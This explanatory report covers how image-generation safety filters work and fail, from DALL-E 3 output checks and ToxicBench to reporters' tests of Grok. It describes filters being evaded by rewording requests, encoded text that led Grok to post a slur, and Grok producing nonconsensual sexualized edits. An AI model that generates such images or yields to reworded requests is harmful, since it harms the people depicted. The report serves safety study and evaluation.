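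While building an output check for DALL-E 3, OpenAI found that a prompt doesn't reliably show whether its image will be safe. It needed training images labeled as safe or unsafe, so it ran a text classifier on the prompts and gave each image its prompt's label. Many labels were wrong, because flagged prompts could still produce safe images. OpenAI then corrected the labels with software that examined the images. Trained on the corrected labels, the check caught 24 of 64 especially hard violations, up from 7, and its false alarm rate on another test fell from 16.9% to 9.6%.

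Some innocent prompts also produced suggestive pictures, particularly of women. To reduce this, OpenAI checked the generated images. When the check detected such a picture, the system generated a new one and steered the generator away from the first result. The rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% on prompts that OpenAI had chosen to provoke the problem.

### The same instructions on different photos

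Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the argument on commercial tools in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. They wrote nine instructions and applied each to the same 660 images, half of them harmless and half showing harmful content such as violence, hate or sexual material. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three asked the tool to blur or hide anything sensitive, and three openly asked for something harmful. A tool that checked only the words would refuse each instruction equally often for both groups of images.

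The commercial tools included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 mini, both older than the companies' current models. The table shows how often each refused.

| Instruction | Image | Gemini refused | GPT refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Harmless | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Neutral | Harmful | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Hide sensitive details | Harmless | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Hide sensitive details | Harmful | 20.2% | 20.5% |
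| Openly harmful | Harmless | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Openly harmful | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% |

For both tools, the wording of the instruction affected refusals far more than the image did. When the instruction was openly harmful, the choice of image changed the refusal rate by less than half a percentage point. The image did have some effect, since both tools refused neutral edits of harmful images more often than neutral edits of harmless ones. Both also refused about a fifth of requests to blur or hide something in a harmful image, although those edits would have made the image safer.

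The 24.2% and 22.4% are not simple failure rates, because some of the requests may be harmless, such as brightening a violent news photo. Yang and colleagues accept that the right response is debatable. They also recorded only whether the tool returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful.

Yang and colleagues also found that OpenAI's moderation software gave neutral edits of harmful images a higher average risk score (0.195) than harmful edits of harmless images (0.113), yet the tools refused the harmful edits more than three times as often. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they had chosen the harmful images by picking those the same software scored highest, which almost guaranteed a high average.

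Sexual images were the exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to harmless images in the sexual category but only 24.4% of edits to harmful ones. In the hateful category, GPT allowed 65.9% of edits to harmless images and 68.1% of edits to hateful ones. Yang and colleagues think the difference reflects more than a decade of work on nudity detectors.

Checking the uploaded photo helps only when the photo is already sexual. The edits on X usually started from ordinary pictures of clothed women, in which a nudity detector finds nothing. In the part of the study closest to this situation, which used 200 everyday photos, Gemini refused 88.8% of the openly harmful instructions and GPT refused 68.5%.

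Gemini refused 3.6% of harmless edits to the everyday photos, and GPT refused 0.7%. Yang and colleagues compare these rates with 14.0% and 11.5% on their main benchmark, but those figures include edits to harmful images. Counting only harmless images, the benchmark rates are 10.9% and 7.0%. These are still well above the rates for everyday photos, so both tools refuse more often when a harmless picture has a risky theme.

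### When the generator understands more than the filter

A prompt filter has to answer quickly, so developers usually build it on a small language model. *InGuard* describes this as a limit on accuracy, because a small model captures less of a sentence's meaning and a larger one takes more computing power. Generators have become much better at interpreting language, so the filter can miss a meaning that the generator draws correctly.

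Leng and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five newer models that handle both language and image generation. They gave the models 50 prompts with complicated or colloquial wording and counted the images that came out as garbled shapes or stray lettering. The two Stable Diffusion versions produced these damaged images 80% and 66% of the time, while none of the newer models exceeded 4.5%. The moderation software rated 99.4% of the damaged images as safe, so part of the older models' apparent safety came from failing to follow the request.

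The prompt's language makes a similar difference. When Leng and colleagues translated a set of prompts into Chinese, the two Stable Diffusion models produced no violations because they could not follow the instructions. Janus and two of the other newer models produced violations in 18% to 24% of their images. A filter that works mainly in English would be a weak safeguard for these newer models.

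Leng and colleagues turned off external safeguards, so these results describe the generators alone. In an extra test, they added an output check, and Janus Pro's violation rate on long English prompts fell from 61% to 44%. Janus Pro was the worst of the models on that set.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that if time-lock puzzles are secure, there are language models that no prompt filter can protect if it runs much faster than the model. A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted message that is quick to write but takes a set amount of computing to read. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and follow a harmful request inside it, but the faster filter can't tell the puzzle from an ordinary prompt.

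The proof doesn't show that any current image tool is such a model. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but say cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses lead to expensive attacks. That is a fair reason for caution, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often real filters fail. It also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, which would cost about as much to run as the model itself.

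*InGuard* describes a way to close the gap that needs less computation. Like SafeGuider, it runs a classifier on the embeddings from the generator's own text encoder, so the filter starts from the same interpretation of the prompt as the generator. The full system isn't a prompt-only filter, because it also examines the half-finished image and stops the generator if it finds a problem. It kept 97.9% to 98.8% of results safe across five open models. However, Alibaba's researchers made the classifier's training and test prompts by the same method, so it may do worse on unfamiliar wording.

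### One million requests

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when prohibited requests are rare. If a tool receives 1,000,000 requests and 1%, or 10,000, are prohibited, a prompt filter that stops 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will miss 500 prohibited requests and block 19,800 allowed ones.

The filter refuses 9,500 prohibited requests and lets 500 through. It also refuses 2% of the 990,000 legitimate requests, which is 19,800. Only 9,500 of its 29,300 refusals, about 32%, are correct.

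Changing the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. The table adds two more invented settings for the same million requests.

| Setting | Prohibited requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Prohibited requests let through | Legitimate requests refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.5% | 2,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
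| Strict | 99% | 6% | 100 | 59,400 | 14% |

Moving the filter from the loose to the middle setting stops 1,500 more prohibited requests and refuses 14,850 more legitimate ones, or about 10 for each prohibited request stopped. Moving from middle to strict stops only 400 more and refuses another 39,600 legitimate requests, or 99 for each. The last few violations are the hardest to catch without refusing legitimate requests because they look most like ordinary requests.

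Cheng and colleagues found the same trade-off in five versions of well-known image tools, which they tested on harmless and harmful prompts. The tools that were better at avoiding harmful pictures also refused more harmless requests (the rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). DALL-E 3 refused 88% of the harmless prompts in one privacy category through ChatGPT but only 7.5% through the API. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because Cheng and colleagues kept prompts that another model tended to refuse. But the gap between the two versions of DALL-E 3 shows how much refusals depend on the software around a generator.

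The share of correct refusals also depends on who uses the tool. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that early users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. This is close to the 32% in the invented example only by coincidence, since OpenAI was checking a small group of invited users, among whom violations were much rarer than 1%.

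By contrast, if 40% of requests on X around New Year had been prohibited, the middle setting would have refused 392,000 of every million requests, and 97% of those refusals would have been correct. The usual complaint that filters annoy innocent users would have carried little weight. The filter would still have let through 20,000 prohibited requests in every million.

These figures count only one attempt per person, but people often try again after a refusal. If all 9,500 people whose prohibited requests failed in the first example tried once more, and the filter again missed 5%, another 475 requests would get through, nearly doubling the original 500. The real number would probably be higher, because users can learn from a refusal which wording to avoid.

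Early filtering saves little computing power when violations are rare, though some developers defend it on those grounds. Yang and colleagues paid 3.9 cents per Gemini edit, so if 10,000 of a million edits were prohibited, generating and discarding them would cost $390 out of a total of $39,000. A better reason to filter early is that the worst material, such as sexual images of children, then never exists, even briefly before an output check rejects it.

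### A language model that reads the whole conversation

A modern language model that reads the entire conversation would do much better than a crude filter in several ways. It can follow slang, indirect descriptions and many languages, which word lists can't. It can connect a harmless-looking message with one sent ten minutes earlier, and it can tell a Minecraft scene from a real attack. If it stopped 99% of prohibited requests in the invented example and wrongly blocked 0.5% of the others, 100 prohibited requests would get through and the tool would refuse 4,950 legitimate ones. Two in three refusals would be correct.

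OpenAI has moved in this direction with ChatGPT Images 2.0. According to OpenAI, classifiers first refuse requests that violate its policy. A separate model that can reason about the policy then checks the text and images going into the generator and the picture that comes out. This deals with "yellow fever" because the model can examine the scene around the words. It is a good answer to the problem, but it doesn't support prompt-only filtering, because the filter also receives the photo and the finished image.

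A model that sees only the conversation has to decide whether to allow a request before the picture exists, and a prompt that usually gives a harmless picture can sometimes give a prohibited one. On X, the conversation was often a single line under a stranger's photo, so it gave little context.

Even a model that receives everything cannot verify consent. The barista's photo looks the same whether she or a stranger uploaded it. If the model accepts a user's word that she agreed, anyone can get the edit by lying, but if it ignores such statements, it refuses photographers who have signed permission. Age is a similar problem because a model can only estimate it from a face.

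X has a record of some facts that the prompt lacks, including who posted each photo and who is asking to edit it. In Bouchaud's data, nearly everyone who tagged Grok in a reply was writing under someone else's post, so a rule that let people edit only photos they had posted would have stopped most sexual edits without checking the prompt's wording. The rule would also stop a friend from fixing the lighting in a group photo, and strangers could still get around it by uploading a copy as their own.

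## Slurs and racist content in generated images

Written slurs should be among the easier kinds of prohibited content to block in generated images. A slur on a sign usually breaks the rules no matter who asked for it, and the filter only has to read the text. Consent and age, the hardest facts for a filter to check in a sexual edit, matter much less here. Racist images without words, such as caricatures, are harder to block because they contain no text to detect. Public tools appear to have produced both, though the evidence for racist scenes is much stronger than the evidence for slurs.

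### Reports from public tools

The best-documented case is from October 2023, when users of the message board 4chan organized to make racist pictures with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which had switched to DALL-E 3 about a week earlier. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes photorealistic caricatures of Jews and pictures that promoted a conspiracy theory about immigration. A guide that sorted "good" propaganda pictures from "bad" ones circulated on two message boards and a white supremacist writer's website. An archive of one 4chan board held 254 posts from the first days of October that mentioned the tool's address, though some of them may have had nothing to do with racist pictures.

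Bellingcat's account is stronger than the later ones because its reporters also tested the tool. The prompt filter seemed to check requests against a fixed list of keywords. It blocked the most notorious names from Nazi history but often accepted less familiar ones. A request that named no terrorist group still produced a cartoon version of an Islamic State execution. A separate check withheld some images after they were generated, but the reporters easily got around both checks.

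The reporters gave some of the same requests to three rival tools. Bing's pictures consistently contained more explicit Nazi symbols, and Midjourney seemed particularly good at keeping such symbols out. The rivals also struggled to draw complicated scenes, so they may have seemed safer partly because they were weaker image generators.

Microsoft told Bellingcat that it was adding "guardrails and filters". It later blocked prompts related to the pictures and reviewed its safeguards, according to the OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters*, a machine-written summary of press reports.

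The slurs Grok posted in March 2025 were in text replies, so they show how a chatbot's filters failed but are little evidence about its image generator. About a week after users could first tag Grok on X, it began posting a slur against Black people, according to the technology site Futurism. Users asked it questions about words or gave it encoded text to decode, without openly ordering it to use the slur, and its replies contained the word in full. One reply spelled out the slur and then called it highly offensive.

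The people who asked these questions wanted a company's account to post the slur in a public thread. Checking the finished reply for the plain spelling would have caught the cases that Futurism describes. But a rule against ever writing the word would be too broad, because dictionaries print slurs to explain them.

Grok's toxic posts in July 2025 appeared to stem from xAI's own update to the chatbot's system prompt, its standing instructions. xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", which it soon removed, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

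The evidence for the next episode, which also involved text rather than images, is thinner. In March 2026 Sky News reported that X was urgently investigating "hate-filled, racist posts" by Grok, but Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) notes that the agency could not immediately verify the video behind the story. Users had asked Grok for "vulgar" remarks, and its replies insulted Hinduism and Islam and falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the Hillsborough stadium disaster, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's X probes 'racist, hate-filled' content generated by Grok AI chatbot*. X removed the posts that Sky News had flagged, but Mint found no sign that X had changed its policies. The OECD's incident database entry, *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts*, summarizes the press coverage and adds no findings about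 the cause.

Only one of these reports, a complaint about Adobe's image tool Firefly, is about a slur drawn into a picture. In *Why would Firefly add a derogeory word/ethic slur to my image*, posted on Adobe's forum, jima58052571 (2026) described asking for a collage to illustrate an article on real estate. The prompt mentioned tax documents, a calculator and a diverse group of people looking at a house. According to the complaint, the resulting image included a slur against Black people.

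An Adobe community manager apologized the same day, promised to pass the feedback to the team, and posted a picture that Firefly's AI assistant had made from the same prompt. The reply didn't explain where the word came from. Image generators often fill the documents they draw with stray lettering, so a short slur can appear by accident. The user linked the word to the request for a diverse group, and a model can learn such an association from its training images. One picture isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

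If the complaint is accurate, a prompt filter could not have helped, because the prompt was harmless. Only a check of the finished image could have blocked the word, and even that would have been difficult because the word also has an innocent meaning.

### Racist edits of real people

No reliable source documents an AI tool adding a slur to a real person's photo in a public reply. The closest evidence is of racist images of real people and edits that mock someone's religion or culture.

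In December 2024, after an update to Grok, photorealistic racist pictures of several football players and managers spread on X, according to the Irish Examiner's *'It is going to get much worse'*, a reprint of The Guardian's *‘Just the start’* (2025). Signify, which tracks online hate on behalf of sports clubs, said reports of abuse had increased since the update. Grok did not yet reply to posts that tagged it, so people must have made the pictures separately and then posted them.

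A year later, public replies did include edits aimed at women's religion and culture. Tenbarge's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* describes WIRED's review of 500 images that Grok generated between January 6 and 9, 2026. In around 5% of them, Grok had followed a user's request to remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing, such as a hijab, sari or nun's habit, or to dress her in it. If the 500 were a random sample, the true share was probably between 3% and 7%.

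The lack of a documented slur is weak evidence that none appeared. The large counts of Grok's images mainly classified people and clothing, so they could easily have missed a word on a shirt. If one in 10,000 of the 4.4 million images Grok posted around New Year contained a slur, there would be 440 such images, but a random sample of 20,000, the size of Bouchaud's, would contain about two.

### The ToxicBench experiment

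Researchers can deliberately generate images that contain offensive text and measure how much of it each safety check catches. The main test is ToxicBench. To build it, Kumar and colleagues ran 2,954 English expressions from two public lists of offensive words through Detoxify, a free classifier for toxic text, and kept the 437 that scored above 0.9. These include racial slurs, ordinary insults and sexual terms.

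Kumar and colleagues inserted the words into 218 sentence templates from an earlier test of drawing text in images, such as requests for a sign or a printed shirt. They used 337 words to train a remedy and 100 different words to test it, so it couldn't pass by memorizing the training words. This gave 73,466 training prompts and 21,800 test prompts.

Kumar and colleagues tested five open generators: FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL, DeepFloyd IF and Infinity. All five drew offensive words on request. The researchers then applied three checks to the images. The first column of the table gives each generator's spelling score for offensive words, out of 100. The score combines precision and recall for the letters that OCR software found in the image.

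| Generator | Spelling score | Detector for unsafe scenes | Stable Diffusion's safety filter | OCR plus Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 97.4 | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.6 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 84.4 | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Infinity | 76.1 | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| SDXL | 42.5 | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

The detector for unsafe scenes looks for content such as nudity and violence, which an image of a panda holding a sign does not contain. Stable Diffusion's filter also targets unsafe scenes but did better. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, the model inside the filter, whose training gave it some ability to connect words in a picture with their meaning. The filter still missed more than half of the images from every generator.

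OCR plus a text classifier was the best of the three checks everywhere, and it worked best on the generators that spelled best. SDXL garbles much of what it writes, so some of the missed images may have contained nothing a person could read either, and its 49.7% doesn't mean that half of its readable slurs escaped. The spelling score also relies on OCR, so it can't distinguish a word the generator drew badly from one the software misread. Kumar and colleagues did not publish a human count of the missed images that were still legible.

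FLUX's results are the clearest because it spelled the words almost perfectly. The check still missed 9.2% of its images. The published rates combine all the words for each generator, so the rate for racial slurs alone is unknown.

Detoxify flagged all the test words when they appeared in the prompt, but this was largely expected because Kumar and colleagues had kept only words that Detoxify scored above 0.9. The result still shows that a prompt filter can stop a slur that is offensive almost wherever it appears, if the user types it in its usual spelling. For such requests, checking the prompt works better than trying to read the image afterwards.

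ToxicBench doesn't cover the 2,517 expressions that its selection step removed, 85% of the original lists. Some were probably too mild to matter, but others will be insults only in some settings. Because ToxicBench leaves out most of the words for which context matters, its detection rates probably overstate how well the checks work.

### Why a misspelled slur gets through

A small spelling error can defeat either step of the OCR check, because the software may misread the letters or the classifier may not recognize the result. If the generator draws the last letter of "Soup today" badly on the café sign from the first section, the OCR software might return "Soup todav". A customer can still read the sign by using the rest of the word, its shape and the surrounding scene. The classifier receives only the text, and because it learned mostly from correctly spelled examples, one changed letter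 can turn a familiar word into a string it has rarely or never seen.

Kumar and colleagues published examples of Stable Diffusion 3 images containing offensive words that were still readable despite errors, but whose extracted text scored below 0.1 for toxicity. The generator made these errors itself, so nobody had to plan them.

One way to fix this is to block near matches as well as exact ones. Closeness is usually measured by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. "Soup todav" is one edit away from "Soup today". But a filter that blocked everything within one edit of an offensive word would also block "duck", and many other harmless words are one edit away from short offensive ones.

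A better classifier could use the rest of the sentence as context, and a model that reads words and images together could also use the scene. Better generators also help, since they misspell less. But a user can still ask for an unusual spelling, and a good generator will draw it exactly as typed.

### Removing the words from the generator

Kumar and colleagues also adapted two existing methods to try to make generators worse at drawing offensive words without affecting harmless ones. AURA, designed for chatbots, calculates the chance that each neuron, a small computing unit in the network, responds more strongly to a random toxic example than to a random harmless one. It weakens neurons for which this chance is above one half, and it weakens the best predictors most. Safe-CLIP retrains CLIP on 165,000 sets of paired safe and unsafe pictures and captions, so that unsafe inputs get embeddings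 like those of their safe counterparts.

To measure the damage, Kumar and colleagues compared the requested words with the words in the picture. Plain Levenshtein distance is misleading because it counts each extra letter as an error, and generators often add filler text when they draw a newspaper. Kumar and colleagues' version splits the picture's text into short runs of neighboring words and uses the run closest to the request. If the request is "Soup today" and the sign reads "Open daily Soup todav from noon", the closest run is "Soup todav" and the distance is 1.

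A good fix increases this distance a lot for offensive text and very little for harmless text. The table shows the changes on Stable Diffusion 3.

| Remedy | Rise for harmless text | Rise for offensive text |
|---|---|---|
| AURA | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Safe-CLIP, as published | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| Safe-CLIP, recalculated | 1.05 | 1.77 |
| Kumar and colleagues' retraining | 0.75 | 2.05 |

AURA damaged ordinary words almost as much as offensive ones. It removed the "r" from a sign meant to read "Spread Joy" and added extra letters to one meant to read "Knowledge is Power". AURA had little effect on FLUX, the model that spelled most accurately, and there it lowered the spelling score more for harmless text (3.4 points) than for offensive text (1.6 points).

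The published Safe-CLIP figures, which look equally bad, don't add up. For harmless text, the paper gives a distance of 1.70 before the treatment, 1.05 after it and a rise of 2.75. These numbers fit only if the last two are swapped, so that the distance rose by 1.05 to 2.75. The same swap fixes the figures for offensive text. If this reading is right, Safe-CLIP was somewhat selective but still considerably damaged harmless text.

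Kumar and colleagues' own remedy, retraining the text encoder, relies on pairs of words. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, for a harmless replacement with similar spelling for each offensive word, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag". If Detoxify still flagged a replacement, they asked again. They then made two copies of CLIP's text encoder, froze one (M*) and trained the other (M̂) to reduce this quantity:

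L = CosSimLoss(M̂(x_offensive), M*(x_harmless))

The frozen copy converts the harmless prompt into an embedding, and the other copy learns to convert the offensive prompt into an embedding that points in the same direction. After enough training, the generator tends to draw the harmless word or a scrambled one. Kumar and colleagues had first tried to make the encoder forget the offensive words, but the training signal was about a billionth, too small for the computer's arithmetic to use.

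On the measure in the table, the retraining damaged offensive text more than twice as much as harmless text, and it worked on words that were not in the training data. Other measures are much less favorable. The spelling score fell from 90.0 to 60.0 for harmless text and from 92.6 to 69.1 for offensive text, so the retrained generator spelled offensive words better than harmless ones. Plain Levenshtein distance rose by about the same amount for both kinds of text.

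Part of this disagreement arises because the spelling score penalizes extra letters, so it can fall when the generator renders the requested word correctly but adds clutter around it. That clutter still makes the tool worse for a café owner who wants a clean sign. Kumar and colleagues also reported 13 combinations of training settings for the method, and offensive text had the higher spelling score in eight of them.

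The remedy also depends on how a generator reads prompts. Kumar and colleagues retrained both of Stable Diffusion 3's CLIP encoders and removed T5. They note that the method doesn't directly apply to Infinity and similar models, which don't use this kind of encoder. Many newer generators read prompts with general language models, so the method would need to be adapted and retested for them.

### Racism without a forbidden word

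An OCR check that read every letter correctly would still miss many racist pictures. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (2024) tested 1,400 prompts in which the drawn text and the scene could each pass as harmless but together made an unsafe picture. Success rates ranged from about 10% to 70% across models, and from 50% to 80% across categories on DALL-E 3. A scene detector and an OCR check working separately could both approve such a picture, so one check has to receive the words and the scene together, as with the "yellow fever" sign.

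A racist message can also be spread over several pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical example from a 1936 Nazi picture book. One page shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer. On a later page, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each drawing is fairly ordinary on its own, and the antisemitic claim comes from their order.

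Current chat-based image tools can keep the same characters across a series of pictures, so they can also be used to illustrate hateful stories. Leng and colleagues collected 4,151 posts from 4chan and had two people select those with a hateful story that unfolds in steps. They turned 55 of the stories into sequences of two to five prompts, each describing an ordinary scene. Using two languages and three drawing styles gave 330 versions, 258 of which targeted Black, East Asian or Jewish people.

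They ran every version three times on each of five models from Google and OpenAI, for 4,950 sessions. The models produced complete sets of pictures in 4,717 sessions, so refusals and other failures stopped fewer than 5%. Human annotators judged that more than 80% of each model's sets conveyed the intended story, including 99.0% of GPT Image 2's. Newer models were more likely than their predecessors to complete the stories because they followed instructions and kept characters consistent more reliably.

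Existing safety software performed badly on these pictures. Among models built for moderation, the best caught 34.9% of the hateful sets and two caught less than 2%. A general model that handles both images and text caught 67.5%. Software that first described all the pictures in a set and then judged the story caught 80.2%.

The most successful check examined all the prompts in a session together. It caught 97.3% of the hateful stories and wrongly flagged 1.82% of the harmless ones. This worked without examining the images because the user has to type the whole story, so the words contain most of its meaning. When the user supplied the first picture, the check also examined that picture and caught 92.6%.

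A false-alarm rate of 1.82% is still high for a tool with many users. If one session in a thousand contained a hateful story, only about 5% of the alarms would be correct. Ordinary sessions would probably cause fewer false alarms than the test did, because Leng and colleagues wrote the harmless stories to closely resemble the hateful ones.

### Current generators and drawn text

ToxicBench's generators date from early 2025 or before, and current commercial tools draw text much better. Published safety tests have not kept up. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) describes drawing text as a native ability of modern image models and notes that its risks "remain rarely evaluated". According to *TYPO* (2026), commercial tools may refuse to write harmful text but draw the same text into a picture, where an OCR check can miss it.

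The broadest recent test of text-heavy pictures is *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 669 requests for pictures with a harmful use, such as forged records, misleading medical posters and hateful propaganda. Eleven generators refused an average of 2.45% of them. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, and Grok Imagine Image 2.0 refused 1.05%.

These rates cover ten subject areas, one of which combines hate, extremism and harassment. Generators may well refuse hateful requests more often than others. But if hateful requests made up a tenth of the set and accounted for every refusal, the average generator would still have refused only about a quarter of them. The test doesn't count slurs separately.

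Zhu and colleagues also found that pictures with better text and data scored higher for carrying out the harmful request, even among pictures made from the same prompt. Better lettering makes a forged receipt more convincing and a hateful poster easier to read. It should also make OCR more reliable, as it did for FLUX, but that only helps if the classifier can recognize what the words are for.

In this test, five dedicated safety models that were given only the image caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard 4, caught 14.6% from the image alone and 43.0% when it was also given the prompt.

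OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model, caught 62.6% when given one broad question about safety. Zhu and colleagues then asked it separately whether the picture contained relevant content, whether that content could do real harm, and whether the design supported the harm. The model also had to check for context that made the picture harmless, as in a museum panel that quotes a slur. With these instructions it caught 90.8%.

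Neither version flagged any of 200 harmless pictures. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean many wrong refusals on a popular tool. The better version needed about 1.6 model calls per image, which is more than a single check but not prohibitive.

Racist pictures are still easier to make with open models because users can remove the filters. For *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) used a language model to turn news captions into harmful prompts, then ran the prompts through five open generators with external filters off. People judged 1,500 of the images and rated 46.0% of those from hate-speech prompts as unsafe, compared with 43.6% for harmful stereotypes and 89.2% for gore.

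Hateful images are hard to judge consistently, and Kharlapenko and colleagues' annotators often disagreed, so the first two rates are less certain than the rate for gore. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also ran automated moderation tools on the images. The tools were usually right when they flagged a picture, but they missed many harmful ones and did poorly on stereotypes and hate speech. An operator relying on them would see few false alarms and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the filter was working.

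## Tests by reporters and security firms

Many laboratory results on racist pictures come from generators running without their outer filters, while reporters with ordinary accounts test the system the public uses. Reporters and security firms usually try only a handful of requests and publish no count, but several of their tests contradicted a company's announcement within days of its release.

### Grok after the January limits

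On January 14, 2026, Musk asked X users whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation. X said the same day that its Grok account would stop editing real people into revealing clothing. Musk was replying to an account closely linked to him, which said it had tried several prompts for nude images and all had failed, according to The Hans India's *X Curbs Grok’s Bikini Edits on Real People*.

Reporters at The Verge, a technology news site, were able to turn photos of real women into sexualized pictures short of nudity, Thubron writes. They used free accounts on X's website and apps, and often succeeded by rephrasing the request. They tested in the UK, where X had promised to block such edits for all users because they were illegal. The Hans India adds that Grok rejected the most obvious commands but accepted milder-sounding ones that sometimes produced nearly the same picture. Grok's website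 sometimes asked for a date of birth, but it accepted any adult birth year without proof.

An output check for real people in revealing clothing would have treated two nearly identical pictures alike, regardless of the prompt. So xAI had probably blocked prompts more than pictures, although an output check could have produced the same result if its threshold happened to fall between the two pictures.

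The Verge later found that Grok also removed men's clothes. A male reporter uploaded photos of himself, and Grok undressed him for free in its app, on X and on its website, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website didn't require an account. X had referred to "real people" in its announcement, not only women. Most of the complaints had come from women, and xAI may have tuned its filter to the requests reported in the news.

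Guardian reporters tested Grok Imagine, the image tool in the separate app, which X's announcement hadn't covered. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that they uploaded photos of clothed women, and the tool made short sexualized videos that went further than they had asked. They could then post the videos on X without any sign of moderation. The posting is harder for X to excuse than the videos themselves, because X had just repeated its "zero tolerance" for unwanted sexual content on its own site.

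On January 26, CBS News tested Grok with a photo of one of its reporters, who had agreed to the test. According to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026), the requests came from a device in the UK, some of them through a VPN (software that makes a device appear to be in another country) set to Belgium or the United States. Grok made sexualized edits both in the free app and in the version for verified X users.

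Grok also told CBS News that it didn't know who was in the photo and so treated the edit as fiction. Like Grok's earlier accounts of itself, that reply is poor evidence of how the filter works. But xAI's rules did depend on whether a person was real, since Musk said Grok's adult mode could show imaginary adults partly nude. A filter for that rule has to guess from a picture whether someone is real, and it will fail to block partly nude images of real people it mistakes for imaginary ones.

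Reuters published the only counts in this group. For *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok prompts with clothed photos of themselves and one another, and invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. These counts are from a repost of the story, LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*.

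Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower figure came from a change at xAI or from chance. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten, so the test is weak evidence of an improvement. Of the other 24 requests, Grok rejected only seven as inappropriate. In other cases it didn't answer, gave a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person.

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade someone. A filter normally can't learn this from a photo, but here it was in the prompt, so even a filter that read only the prompt could have refused. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests.

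### Famous women on Grok's website

In June 2026, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to pictures and videos made with Grok Imagine and stored on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualized material, some of it made without the subject's consent, according to Social Media Today's *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberging des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the subjects included celebrities and an American elected official. xAI removed the content after WIRED asked about it, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

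This was mostly a search for existing images, so it tested hosting more than filtering. A link that works in June doesn't prove that Grok made the picture in June, though users had shared some of the links on X in the preceding days. Hosting is a separate failure and is easier to fix, because a company can rescan pictures stored on its own website at any time, with better software than it had when they were new.

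WIRED also tried two of the Grok prompts on other chatbots. According to Clubic, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused both, while Gemini accepted one. Claude's refusal is less meaningful because it has no image generator. Clubic notes that guides to getting around Grok's limits were circulating publicly, so users didn't need to find a workaround themselves to repeat WIRED's results.

### Removing a hijab

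In October 2026, the Guardian tested whether chatbots would make an edit that doesn't involve nudity. Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, had posted a photo of a real Muslim woman, altered to show her without her hijab and long dress. Nobody established which software had altered it, or whether it was an AI tool. The Guardian asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid involving a real person.

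ChatGPT and Grok removed a hijab from an AI-generated image of a woman, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini Removed a Hijab From an AI-Generated Image* (2026). Gemini first replied that it couldn't remove clothing or head coverings from photos of real people without their consent. It removed the hijab when the reporters instead asked for a broader change to the woman's appearance. Claude replied that it couldn't edit images and wouldn't make this edit if it could.

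The tools handled other head coverings inconsistently. ChatGPT removed a Sikh turban and a nun's habit. Gemini refused to remove the turban until the reporters reworded the request, but it removed the habit, even though its stated reason for refusing to remove the hijab should have applied to the habit too.

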